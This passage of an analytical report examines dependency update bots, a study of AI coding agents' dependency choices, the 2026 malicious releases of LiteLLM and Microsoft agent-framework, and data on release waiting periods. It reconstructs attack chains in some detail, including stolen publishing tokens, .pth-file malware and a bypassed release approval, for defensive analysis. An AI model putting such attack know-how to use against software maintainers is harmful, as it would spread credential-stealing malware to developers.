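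Later studies found higher merge rates. Alfadel and colleagues found in 2021 that developers merged 65% of Dependabot's security pull requests, most of them within a day, according to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022). In the 2022 paper's own sample of 1,823 GitHub projects, developers merged about 70% of Dependabot's ordinary pull requests, half of them within about four hours. They merged slightly more of the security updates, 74% to 76%, but took longer on average to do so.

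These merge rates don't measure the share of vulnerabilities fixed. When He and colleagues looked at ten pull requests that had closed without a merge, they found that Dependabot had closed nine of them because a newer version had come out or a developer had updated by hand. Merge times are counted from when the bot opens the pull request, not from when the fix is released, and the four-hour median covers only merged pull requests.

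The study's best evidence on delay comes from 613 npm projects. For each project, the study averaged the age gap between the version in use and the newest version of each direct dependency, which it calls technical lag.

| Time of measurement | Mean lag | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before adopting Dependabot | 73.7 days | 16.3 days |
| Day of adoption | 49.0 days | 14.0 days |
| 90 days after | 25.4 days | 3.6 days |

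The mean lag fell by about 24 days after projects adopted Dependabot, but it had already fallen by about 25 days in the 90 days before. A regression that allows for the earlier trend estimated a sudden drop of 31 days at adoption. This suggests that Dependabot helped, though the drop could also be explained by teams installing the bot during a general cleanup of their dependencies. About a third of the projects were reducing their lag before adoption.

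The choice of projects also biases the results in Dependabot's favor. Every project in the sample had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, and the analysis of lag excluded projects that stopped using the bot within 90 days. Projects that use bots may be unusual even among popular projects. In Tanaka and colleagues' 2026 sample, 1,529 of 9,165 popular repositories (17%) had a Dependabot configuration file, although some of the others may have used Renovate or only Dependabot's security updates.

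Too many notifications can undo some of the benefit of automatic updates. The five packages that Dependabot updated most often in He and colleagues' sample were all development tools, which usually don't run in the finished program. One of them accounted for 29,352 pull requests. Pinning adds more pull requests, because every new release then needs a change to the requirements list. Renovate's *dependency pinning* warns that a maintainer might receive ten new ones a day.

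Many teams reduced their use of Dependabot or stopped using it. More than half of the Dependabot configurations checked for updates daily, but developers in 336 projects had at some point made the checks less frequent. Another 206 projects (11.3%) had dropped Dependabot altogether. Only 27 gave a reason, most often that it sent too many notifications. Most of the 206 still automated their updates, as 141 moved to another bot or built their own automation.

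Fear of breaking changes is harder to remove. To reduce it, Dependabot shows a compatibility score, the percentage of other projects whose tests passed after the same update, but only 3.4% of the pull requests had one. Developers merged 80% of the pull requests with a perfect score and 30% of those with a score below 80%. Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the update. Rombaut and colleagues found that many of Greenkeeper's warnings about breaking updates were false alarms caused by problems in a project's own test system.

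Merging updates automatically avoids waiting for a person to review them. He et al. found that outside tools had automatically merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. GitHub had declined to build automatic merging into Dependabot because it could let malicious dependencies spread without maintainers noticing. The researchers' evidence supports using automation to keep dependencies current, but they did not measure how often malicious dependencies spread this way, so they could not show whether skipping human review reduces exposure overall.

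### AI coding agents as updaters

Developers increasingly leave dependency changes to AI coding agents. Singla and colleagues compared 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and by people, counting only vulnerabilities already public when each pull request was opened. The agents' changes added 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while the people's changes fixed 1,316 more than they added.

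| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the sample | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Additions | 45.0% | about 47% |
| Version updates | 25.5% | 15.8% |
| Removals | 29.5% | about 37% |
| Vulnerable dependencies introduced | 924 | 659 |
| Vulnerable dependencies fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

People made far more dependency changes per pull request than agents did, and a larger share of those changes were removals, which count as fixes if the removed version was vulnerable. This could make agents' choices look worse than they were, but a rough calculation suggests that the kinds of change explain only a small part of the difference in totals.

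When people added or updated a dependency, they chose a known vulnerable version 1.64% of the time. When they updated or removed one, they fixed a vulnerability 5.85% of the time. If agents had matched those rates across their own mix of changes, they would have introduced about 617 vulnerable dependencies and fixed about 1,714, a net reduction of roughly 1,100. Agents introduced about 300 more than that and fixed about 890 fewer, so most of the gap between agents and people comes from vulnerabilities that agents didn't fix.

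Agents may not be worse than people at the same job, because their tasks probably differed. A person who sets out to clean up old dependencies will fix many vulnerabilities, while an agent told to add a login page may fix none. Singla and colleagues recognize this and therefore treat the human figures as context. The largest human pull requests were also much bigger than the largest from agents. A fairer test would give people and agents the same projects and instructions.

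The study also examines only requirements lists, so it misses fixes that change just the lock file. Its figures for version choice are easier to interpret than the totals. Agents picked a known vulnerable version in 2.46% of additions and updates, about one and a half times the human rate, and a patched version existed for 87% of those choices. Fixing an agent's choice required moving to a new major version in 36.8% of cases, compared with 12.9% for people. This suggests agents often chose versions from old release series, perhaps ones from their training data.

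Newer agents seem to have largely overcome this problem in Python and JavaScript. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any packages. In runs where the agent declared the expected dependency, Opus set a version requirement that excluded the latest release 29% of the time and DeepSeek 39%, but neither excluded it in any of the 44 PyPI runs or 17 npm runs.

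All 60 runs involving GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for building and testing software, produced an outdated version. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. The agents did well in Python and JavaScript mainly because they used commands that look up the newest release. They had no such command for GitHub Actions and relied on memory, so they wrote version 4 of a common action when version 7 was current.

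An update bot may eventually correct an agent's choice of an outdated version, but only after the developer uploads the code. By then the agent may already have installed and run that version. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks the registry before the agent can save a requirement. If the version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and specifies which version to use. This corrected 93% of the outdated choices by Opus and 96% of those by DeepSeek.

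The test measured whether versions were current, not whether they were vulnerable, and it covered new features rather than repairs to old dependencies. It therefore does not show whether newer agents would fix more of the vulnerabilities already in a project. YUL's rule also adds risk, because an agent that must always accept the newest version may install a malicious release minutes after an attacker publishes it.

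## Attacks on agent framework packages in 2026

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, and developers who installed the newest release immediately risked installing malware. Many agent frameworks use LiteLLM to call different providers' models, so developers could install a malicious version without having chosen the package. On November 17, attackers published two malicious versions of an agent framework itself, Microsoft's agent-framework.

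The malware in both attacks stole credentials. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, it ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, a server that forwards model requests to providers. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Both malicious versions of agent-framework also used .pth files.

### From a security scanner to two bad releases

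LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner from the company Aqua Security. The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, got to LiteLLM through this scanner in four steps:

1. In late February, they stole an access token by exploiting a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository, according to Akamai (2026). Aqua didn't replace all of its credentials afterwards, so the attackers kept their access, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.
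2. On March 19, they published a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4. They also altered 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, the ready-made step that runs the scanner during a build.
3. LiteLLM's build installed Trivy without fixing its version. The malicious code then copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).
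4. On March 24, they used the token to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC, followed 13 minutes later by version 1.82.8.

The third step is the least certain. Snyk places the theft in GitHub Actions, but BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* connects it to CircleCI, another build service. LiteLLM's maintainers wrote only that they believed the attack came through Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. FutureSearch found no tag or release for either version in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, which fits a direct upload with a stolen token.

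Other Trivy users could have received the malicious code even if they had pinned the GitHub Action to an old version tag, because anyone who controls a GitHub repository can move its tags to different code. PyPI therefore advises developers to specify a commit hash, which identifies the exact contents. The LiteLLM attackers, however, published their malicious releases under new version numbers, so an exact pin to an older version still protected users.

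Hash checks did not protect new installs of a malicious version. Snyk points out that the files matched the hashes listed on PyPI because the attackers had published them with valid credentials.

### How long the bad versions were available

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until his machine ran out of memory. Without that bug, the attack might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

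FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in 46 minutes, but the published figures differ a good deal:

| Source | Time available | Time of quarantine (UTC) | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 or 13:24, depending on which upload it counts from | Over 119,000 |
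| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 | Not given |

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its timeline fits the other events of that day. According to Snyk, McMahon opened his public report at 11:48, 23 minutes after FutureSearch says the quarantine began. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, or at about 11:58 if it counted from the first version.

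The two download counts are compatible if FutureSearch's covers only the first part of the attack. Its count averages about 1,020 downloads a minute. The other 72,000 or so would have come over the next 106 minutes, at about 680 a minute.

With the longer window, a project that makes one fresh install a day would have had about an 11% chance of installing a bad version, rather than the roughly 3% estimated from a 46-minute window. A one-hour waiting period would not have been long enough.

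### Why downloads are not victims

FutureSearch treats the 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 by pip as 23,142 environments in which the malware ran. That figure is probably too high, because one machine can download a package many times, and a build server often downloads it again for every job. Security companies and mirror sites also download packages without running them. Another 14,532 of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, in which the malware ran only if a program loaded the proxy.

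Download counts can also understate the harm. An installer may save a downloaded package and reuse it in several environments, and a single build server may store credentials for a whole company's systems. LiteLLM asked anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check for the bad versions, a cutoff that allows for some error in the time PyPI removed them.

### Which constraints let the bad versions in

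FutureSearch searched PyPI for every package that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency. It found 2,337, of which 2,054 (88%) allowed at least one of the malicious versions.

| Constraint on LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Share | Allowed a bad version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any version | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Lower limit only | 1.80 or later | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Upper limit above the bad versions | 1.0 or later, below 2.0 | 383 | 16% | Yes |
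| Upper limit below the bad versions | 1.0 or later, below 1.82 | 74 | 3% | No |
| Exact pin to a safe version | Exactly 1.80.0 | 209 | 9% | No |

Of the 457 packages that set an upper version limit, only 74 excluded the malicious versions. Developers usually set an upper limit to keep out the next major version, which may break their code. The attackers numbered their releases as small updates, which a limit of "below 2.0" allows.

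PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs that day took the newest version. FutureSearch's much higher figure of 88% is the share of packages, not installs, whose published constraints allowed a bad version, and it gives a package with ten users the same weight as one with a million. Many installs presumably used lock files or pins that kept an older version, even where a framework's constraint would have allowed the new one. PyPI's estimate is rough because it compares downloads of the bad versions over two and a half hours on a Tuesday with LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week.

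A lock file protected a project if someone had created it before the attack and nobody refreshed it while the malicious versions were available. Consistent with this, FutureSearch found that downloads of safe versions came disproportionately through uv, which many projects use with a lock file, while downloads of malicious versions came disproportionately through pip. A framework's own lock file does not protect people who install the framework afresh.

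LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, was safe for a similar reason. Its requirements were pinned, and it did not use the malicious packages from PyPI. People who built their own images that morning with an unpinned LiteLLM did not have this protection.

FutureSearch counted only direct dependents, so the 2,337 excludes packages that required LiteLLM only through an agent framework. Users of those packages could also have received a bad version. McMahon's own machine shows how easily this could happen.

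### The claim of 434,000 pipelines

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK (2026) gave much larger figures in a press release, announcing an exposure "affecting 434,000 software pipelines" and more than 2,500 organizations. A pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests and publishes a program, so the headline seems to describe 434,000 separate build systems.

CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the figure counts captured files and transfers of stolen data, not distinct pipelines, runs or jobs. One file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, but CloudSEK had not removed duplicates. A team that ran the same build 50 times could therefore have contributed about 50 files.

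Hudson Rock (2026), another security company, obtained an archive of 433,909 stolen files, which is almost certainly the source of the rounded figure. It linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 company domains, or about 48 per domain. The number of dumps is very close to PyPI's 119,000 downloads, probably by coincidence, since one download could produce several dumps and many dumps could not be linked to any company.

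The archive may also contain data that the attackers stole without using LiteLLM. Corgea (2026) cites SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, as saying that many of the named organizations were probably exposed earlier, through Trivy. Corgea also reports that StepSecurity, another security company, counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organizations for March 19 to 24, a period that began five days before the malicious LiteLLM releases.

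Even a correct match between a file and a company doesn't show that anyone used the stolen credentials. The Hacker News stresses this point about the companies on the list, which include NVIDIA, Cisco and Siemens. A match can also identify the wrong part of a company. GitGuardian (2026) describes a file that contained a SiriusXM email address but came from the systems of AdsWizz, a subsidiary.

Some downstream harm is confirmed. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained the unauthorized activity. Checkmarx, a security company, said attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories. CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, linked the same attack to the theft of 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

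Credentials stolen in the campaign remained a danger after the packages were removed. In July, the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use them long after the theft.

### How the frameworks responded

Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names CrewAI, Browser Use, DSPy, Agno and Camel-AI among the projects that depended directly on LiteLLM. Snyk lists ten projects that filed code changes or security issues on the day of the attack to avoid the compromised versions, including CrewAI, DSPy, OpenHands and Strands Agents. It lists an eleventh, the coding tool Aider, as safe because it had pinned its LiteLLM version. These records show that the maintainers reacted quickly, but not how many of their users had already installed the malware.

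The simplest response was to tighten the version constraint on LiteLLM. PraisonAI's maintainers limited it to version 1.82.6 and reported that the attack had not affected their project. LiteLLM was a core requirement of the main praisonai package but optional in praisonai-agents. Such a limit blocks known malicious versions, but it also blocks future fixes until the maintainers raise it. PraisonAI's maintainers planned to do so once LiteLLM had completed its review.

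A CrewAI guide explains how to use the framework without LiteLLM by connecting directly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Azure and Amazon. LiteLLM remains a fallback for more than 100 other providers. One reason the guide gives is that fewer packages mean fewer potential supply-chain risks. This is true for a developer who installs only one provider's client, but replacing LiteLLM with five separate clients may not shrink the dependency tree.

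In May 2026, attackers also published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python client for the model provider Mistral. According to LiteLLM (2026), its users weren't affected because LiteLLM doesn't install mistralai and instead calls Mistral's service through httpx, a general web package. So having fewer dependencies protected them, as it had in March for people who didn't use LiteLLM.

A single package can add many others to a dependency tree, as in the DSPy framework. According to its PyPI page, an unofficial version called *dspy-lite* cuts an installation from 72 packages to 30 by replacing LiteLLM with a much smaller package, litelm, and making numpy optional. If every package had a 0.1% yearly risk of a malicious release, the combined risk would fall from about 7.0% to 3.0%. But the user would also have to trust the maintainers of dspy-lite and litelm, which could easily matter more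 than the lower package count.

DSPy's maintainers made a more gradual change. Version 3.3 introduced DSPy's own format for requests to models, to replace inputs and responses modeled on those of OpenAI and LiteLLM. This should make LiteLLM easier to replace, but it doesn't by itself remove the package from an installation.

### LiteLLM's second attack

LiteLLM's maintainers paused releases for a week after the March attack. They hired outside investigators and rebuilt the release system with isolated stages and short-lived credentials, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*. FutureSearch had argued that one such measure, Trusted Publishing, would have prevented the attack. Trusted Publishing ties each upload to a project's official build process, so a stolen PyPI token alone is not enough to publish a release.

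On October 21, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM through its official build process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key for an internal service, which someone had accidentally committed to a public repository in May. The team removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used it to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization.

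The attacker used that access to steal tokens from two more engineers, then changed the release tool to build from a malicious repository. When they couldn't get this change approved, they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish more often. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

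The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC. It stayed on PyPI until 13:23 and in the Docker registries until 14:20. The attackers' release included the official Docker image, which had been safe in March. GitGuardian warns anyone who pulled the tags "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" that day. These tags move to each new image, so they work like floating constraints. A user who had pinned an older image would not have received the malicious one.

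GitGuardian says no evidence connects the March and October attackers. Neither attack started with a package in LiteLLM's requirements list, so auditing that list would not have revealed the compromised scanner in March or the exposed key in October.

### Microsoft Agent Framework

On November 17, 2026, attackers published agent-framework 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at about 21:08. By about 21:30, neither version was available on PyPI, so the attack lasted roughly 55 minutes. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, gives this timeline. The malware mainly searched for credentials for build systems and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

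Agent-framework gets about 41,000 downloads a week, and LiteLLM gets roughly 400 times as many. At the average rate, people would download agent-framework about 220 times in 55 minutes. Some of those downloads would be older versions because of pins and lock files. This is a rough estimate, since downloads vary with the time of day and the attack happened during working hours in the United States.

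The malware sent each set of stolen data to webhook.site, a public service that records web requests. The attackers limited the damage by using the service's free tier, which accepts at most 100 requests per address. Wiz confirmed that the service had captured no more than 50. The number of affected machines could be lower than the number of captured requests, because the malware could send a new request each time Python started, or higher, because it did not retry failed transfers. A single request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

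The cause was unconfirmed on the day of the attack, and Microsoft does not appear to have published an explanation since. The evidence suggests that the attackers uploaded version 1.26.1 outside the normal release process. Microsoft's GitHub repository had no tag or release for 1.26.1, and the main code contained no malware. Microsoft normally publishes each version in two file formats, along with a matching version of agent-framework-core. The attackers published 1.26.1 in only one format, and it still required version 1.26.0 of the core.

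A stolen publishing token would explain all of this, but other kinds of access to the PyPI account might too. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole the token for durabletask, another Microsoft package, and uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes. According to StepSecurity, those versions also had no matching releases on GitHub, and Microsoft confirmed the attack. Wiz has not linked the two incidents.

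Users were exposed if they did a fresh install of agent-framework during those 55 minutes and their version constraint allowed the new releases. The only malicious versions Read reports are of the thin agent-framework package, so a developer who installed agent-framework-core directly would not have received the malware.

### Testing the three claims

Two attacks are enough to test whether each practice would have blocked these particular routes, but not to determine how often attackers target agent frameworks or whether frameworks with fewer dependencies suffer fewer attacks. That would require data on many frameworks, including those that attackers left alone or failed to compromise. Defenders also discovered both attacks within hours, so the cases provide little evidence about malicious releases that stay hidden for weeks.

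The number of direct dependencies did not indicate the risk in either case. A copy of LiteLLM's requirements list from around the time of the March attack names 12 required packages, and Microsoft's agent-framework has one. Both figures fall within LibVulnWatch's low-risk band of fewer than 20. Trivy is not on LiteLLM's list because LiteLLM needs it only to build releases. Installing LiteLLM therefore does not install Trivy, yet Trivy's compromise led to malware on users' machines. In Microsoft's case, the malware was in the framework itself, so even a version with no dependencies could have delivered it.

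Developers who had no LiteLLM anywhere in their dependency tree could not install its compromised versions, and those who used only Microsoft's core package avoided the November attack. These examples support removing packages that a project doesn't need, but they don't justify judging a framework by its number of direct dependencies, because LiteLLM could also be installed as a transitive dependency.

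Floating version constraints, which allow automatic updates, helped the attackers twice in March. LiteLLM's build installed a malicious version of the Trivy scanner because Trivy's version wasn't pinned, and then users who hadn't pinned LiteLLM installed malicious versions of it. The November attack relied on fresh installs in the same way.

An update bot with human review would have been safer, but it is unclear by how much. In March and November, a careful reviewer might have noticed that the new version had no matching release on GitHub. That check would have been less useful in October, when the release came from LiteLLM's official build process. A project's tests might also have installed the malware before anyone reviewed the proposed update. By November, Dependabot's default three-day wait would have delayed an ordinary update to agent-framework 1.26.1, but it had no effect on a developer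 who ran a fresh install by hand.

The main benefit of automatic updates is that they remove known vulnerabilities faster. Neither case tests this benefit, because the attackers didn't need an unpatched flaw in the user's program.

An SBOM could have helped people find affected programs, especially where LiteLLM was a transitive dependency, but it could not have stopped either attack. An SBOM made from LiteLLM's requirements list would not have included Trivy, so LiteLLM's team would have needed a separate inventory of its build tools.

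Many of the affected environments were also temporary. A build server may create an environment, install packages, run the tests and delete everything a few minutes later. An SBOM for the finished program may not match what that job installed. In March, LiteLLM therefore published scripts to search the logs of past build jobs for the two compromised versions.

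## How long malicious releases last, and whether waiting to update helps

In 2026, the malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework all disappeared from PyPI within three hours of publication. An installer set to ignore releases less than a day old would not have installed them. Some other attacks lasted far longer, so the value of waiting depends on how common those longer attacks are.

### Fourteen attacks since 2024

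In November 2025, William Woodruff made an influential case for waiting periods, based on a tally of ten attacks. The blog post *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) disagrees with him but quotes his finding that eight of the ten had windows of less than a week and that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. Woodruff's cases include the widely reported attacks on XZ Utils, Ultralytics, Nx, chalk and Solana's web3.js. He called them a "very small sample set", and his claim, as Willison (2025) quotes it, is about highly visible attacks that affect many people.

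The table below extends the record to November 2026. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) gives the durations for XZ Utils, Nx, TanStack and the two Shai-Hulud attacks. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash) gives those for Solana web3.js, Ultralytics and Gluestack. The figure for chalk and debug comes from GitHub, and those for telnyx and the March attack on LiteLLM come from PyPI. The axios times come from the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer copied to a security mailing list (*Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, 2026).

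| Package or attack | Date, with times in UTC where known | Time available | Shortest wait (1, 3 or 7 days) that clearly avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils (file compression) | March 2024 | About 5 weeks | None |
| Solana web3.js (cryptocurrency) | December 2024 | About 5 hours | 1 day |
| Ultralytics (image recognition) | December 2024 | 1 to 2 days | 3 days |
| Gluestack (app interfaces) | June 2025 | Some days, under a week | 7 days |
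| Nx (build tool) | August 2025 | About 4 hours | 1 day |
| chalk and debug | September 2025 | About 2 hours | 1 day |
| Shai-Hulud (many npm packages) | September 2025 | 1 to 3 days | 7 days |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 (many npm packages) | November 2025 | 1 to 3 days | 7 days |
| LiteLLM | March 24, 2026, 10:39 to 13:11 | 2 h 32 min | 1 day |
| telnyx (phone and messaging service) | 2026 | 3 h 42 min | 1 day |
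| axios (web requests) | March 31, 2026, 00:21 to 03:15 | 2 h 54 min | 1 day |
| TanStack (web development) | May 2026 | About 30 minutes | 1 day |
| LiteLLM | October 21, 2026, 11:40 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min | 1 day |
| agent-framework | November 17, 2026, 20:35 to about 21:30 | About 55 minutes | 1 day |

Waiting one day to update would clearly have avoided nine of the fourteen attacks, waiting three days ten, and waiting seven days thirteen. These counts assume that the wait applied to every install and that the registry would still have removed the release as quickly as it did. All six attacks from 2026 ended within four hours. Across these six and Woodruff's ten, 14 of 16 attacks lasted less than a week.

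The rise from ten to thirteen depends on the attacks with the vaguest records, so it is a weaker argument for waiting a full week than it appears. Daniakash describes the Gluestack window only as "days", and Dreizler gives both one day and three days for each Shai-Hulud attack. Shai-Hulud was a worm that stole publishing credentials from the machines it infected and used them to publish infected versions of more packages, including more than 500 versions in the first attack. An individual version may have been available for much less time than the attack lasted, so a shorter wait could have avoided many of them. However, daniakash puts the Nx window at about a day instead of four hours, and if that is right, a one-day wait might have failed.

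The sources also differ on when npm removed the first malicious version of axios. Endor Labs' *npm axios compromise* reports that it was available for about three and a half hours, which implies removal at about 03:51. By either account, it was available for well under a day.

The table covers only packages, so it omits attacks on three GitHub Actions (Trivy, tj-actions and reviewdog). daniakash counts all three attacks as preventable with a seven-day wait, but this is doubtful for Trivy and tj-actions. In those two, the attackers changed the code behind existing version tags, so there was no new version to delay.

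### Other counts of what waiting would have stopped

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a more systematic count, covering 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials or token to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten of the attacks were on npm and two were on PyPI. A strict one-day wait before updating would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases (88%).

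That is higher than nine in fourteen, partly because Santos-Grueiro counted releases instead of attacks. Santos-Grueiro also included only releases with an advisory or postmortem that listed the malicious versions and attributed them to stolen credentials. This excludes XZ Utils, whose attacker had become a trusted maintainer. The study includes only one or two packages from each large campaign, which keeps a worm with hundreds of victims from dominating the result.

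The study also tested another defense on the same releases. The JavaScript installer pnpm can refuse a version that has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier versions, for example because it lacks a record of the build that produced it. This rule flagged 17 of the 41 releases, but attackers with the same access could have got 15 of those past it by adding the evidence. Waiting did better because it doesn't require anyone to identify a malicious release when it is installed.

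GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents to support Dependabot's default three-day wait. The review is apparently the one by daniakash, who chose the incidents that developers were most likely to have heard of. By daniakash's count, a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of them, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. Several of those eight were not malicious releases of a public package, including the Log4j flaw, which was accidental, and the 2020 breach of SolarWinds, which makes proprietary software.

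The review supports a three-day wait less strongly than a seven-day wait. One of the 11 malicious releases, a package called torchtriton that targeted PyTorch users in December 2022, stayed up for about five days, longer than a three-day wait. But most of the 11 lasted less than a day, so whether to wait at all matters more than whether to wait three days or seven.

### Attacks that outlast the wait

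XZ Utils is the extreme case among these figures. According to Bastion's *12 Best Practices to Prevent Software Supply Chain Attacks*, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years before becoming a maintainer. Daniakash therefore lists the attack's window as "2+ years", but for most of that time there was no malicious release to install. Dreizler's figure of five weeks is a better measure of how long developers would have had to wait to avoid the backdoor. A developer who waited a week, or even a month, could still have installed it.

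Whether waiting to update helps depends more on how quickly a malicious release is discovered than on how the attacker introduced it. GitHub acknowledges that a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainers, or a compromised build system, but waiting can help against the last of these. LiteLLM's malicious October release came from its official build process and lasted less than two hours, so a one-day wait would have protected users from it.

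Lists of known attacks also make discovery look faster than it is, because recent malicious releases that take a long time to find aren't on them yet. Conspicuous attacks on well-known packages are also the most likely to be reported. The model whose results were unfavorable to waiting assumed that a fifth of malicious releases stay hidden for 60 days on average. Only one of the fourteen attacks lasted more than a week, so that assumption looks pessimistic, but the record is too incomplete to rule it out.

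### What each tool delays

An update bot can apply a waiting period by delaying its proposal to adopt a new version, and an installer can apply one by restricting the versions its resolver can choose.

Whether the wait is set in Dependabot or in the installer matters most for transitive packages. The axios attackers put their malware in a separate package, plain-crypto-js, and made the new axios versions depend on it. A project could install both without naming either if another package it used required axios. A wait in Dependabot would not have affected a fresh install of that project, since it controls only when pull requests appear. A wait in the installer should have prevented the attack, because the resolver applies the same restriction to transitive packages as to direct ones.

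| Tool | What it delays | Default wait | Security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Pull requests for version updates | 3 days since July 2026 | Exempt |
| Renovate | Its own updates | 3 days for npm packages in its "best practices" settings | Exempt |
| uv | Choice of any recent release | None as of August 2026 | Developer must make an exception |
| pip | Choice of any recent release | None as of spring 2026 | Developer must make an exception |
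| npm | Choice of any recent release | None as of March 2026 | Developer must make an exception |

Until GitHub changed Dependabot's default on July 14, projects that hadn't configured a waiting period had none. The new default covers every package ecosystem that Dependabot supports on github.com, and projects can choose a different delay or opt out. *Package managers need to cool down* is the source for the Renovate default. Renovate has had a delay setting since 2019, but Tanaka and colleagues explain that it wasn't originally meant to avoid malicious releases. npm lets maintainers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the build of a project that had already adopted it.

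More recently, installers have added support for update delays. According to Willison (2026), uv has accepted relative delays such as "7 days" since December 2025, and npm added its delay setting in February 2026. The first version of pip's setting, in January, accepted only a fixed date, which developers had to keep moving forward, but pip added relative delays in April.

Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) illustrates the effect in uv with a hypothetical example. A project uses LiteLLM 1.80.2 and allows any version below 2.0. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old and safe, and 1.80.8 is a day old and malicious. An ordinary upgrade installs 1.80.8. With a one-week wait, uv still upgrades the project, but to 1.80.6, the newest release that is at least a week old.

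Developers have to maintain some exceptions to the setting. If a registry doesn't report when a package was uploaded, uv can't determine the package's age, so the developer has to exempt it. Semgrep, a security company, also exempted its internal packages so that its engineers wouldn't have to wait a week for one another's changes. It set a fixed cutoff date for a package it had adopted a few days earlier, which let it keep that version while blocking newer ones.

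A default wait can also have exceptions. Since version 11, pnpm has had a one-day wait by default, but Santos-Grueiro explains that it will install a newer release if no version the project permits is old enough. If a project required exactly schema 2.9 and an attacker had published that version an hour earlier, pnpm would install it. In later pnpm releases, if a developer sets the wait explicitly, pnpm allows no such exceptions and also checks the versions already in the lock file.

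Exempting security fixes from the wait greatly reduces the downside of waiting, but attackers may be able to exploit the exemption. Insanitybit suggests that an attacker could publish a malicious version and then report a vulnerability in the previous one, so that update bots would treat the malicious version as an urgent fix. This is plausible, but a public database would have to accept the report, and the report would draw attention to the package when the attacker needed it to go unnoticed. PyPI advises combining a wait with a vulnerability scanner, so that developers know when an exception is worth making.

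### How many projects wait

Few projects set a waiting period before Dependabot had one by default. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that had a Dependabot configuration and had been active since July 2025, when the waiting-period setting became generally available. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had adopted a waiting period. Only three removed it, while they investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, and all three later restored it.

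The researchers could identify why maintainers added a wait in 92 of the 135 cases, and security played a part in 83 of those. In 43 cases, the maintainers were responding to a warning from an automated checker such as zizmor, which looks for risky settings in build workflows. Many maintainers may have added a wait to clear a warning, without weighing the risk of delayed fixes against the risk of attacks.

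Tanaka and colleagues found 244 general delays, of which 157 (64.3%) were seven days. The delays ranged from 2 to 42 days. One repository can have more than one delay because ecosystems such as npm and pip can have separate settings. Maintainers who later changed a general delay always lengthened it, from three or four days to seven.

Nearly half of the settings (116 of 251) applied to GitHub Actions, where waiting to update gives little protection unless the project also pins each action to a commit hash.

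Adopters also had more dependencies, with a median of 187 compared with 91.5 for other repositories. After adjusting for the number of contributors, bot pull requests and other features, the researchers found no clear link between dependency count and adoption, so projects more exposed to malicious releases were not clearly more likely to protect themselves.

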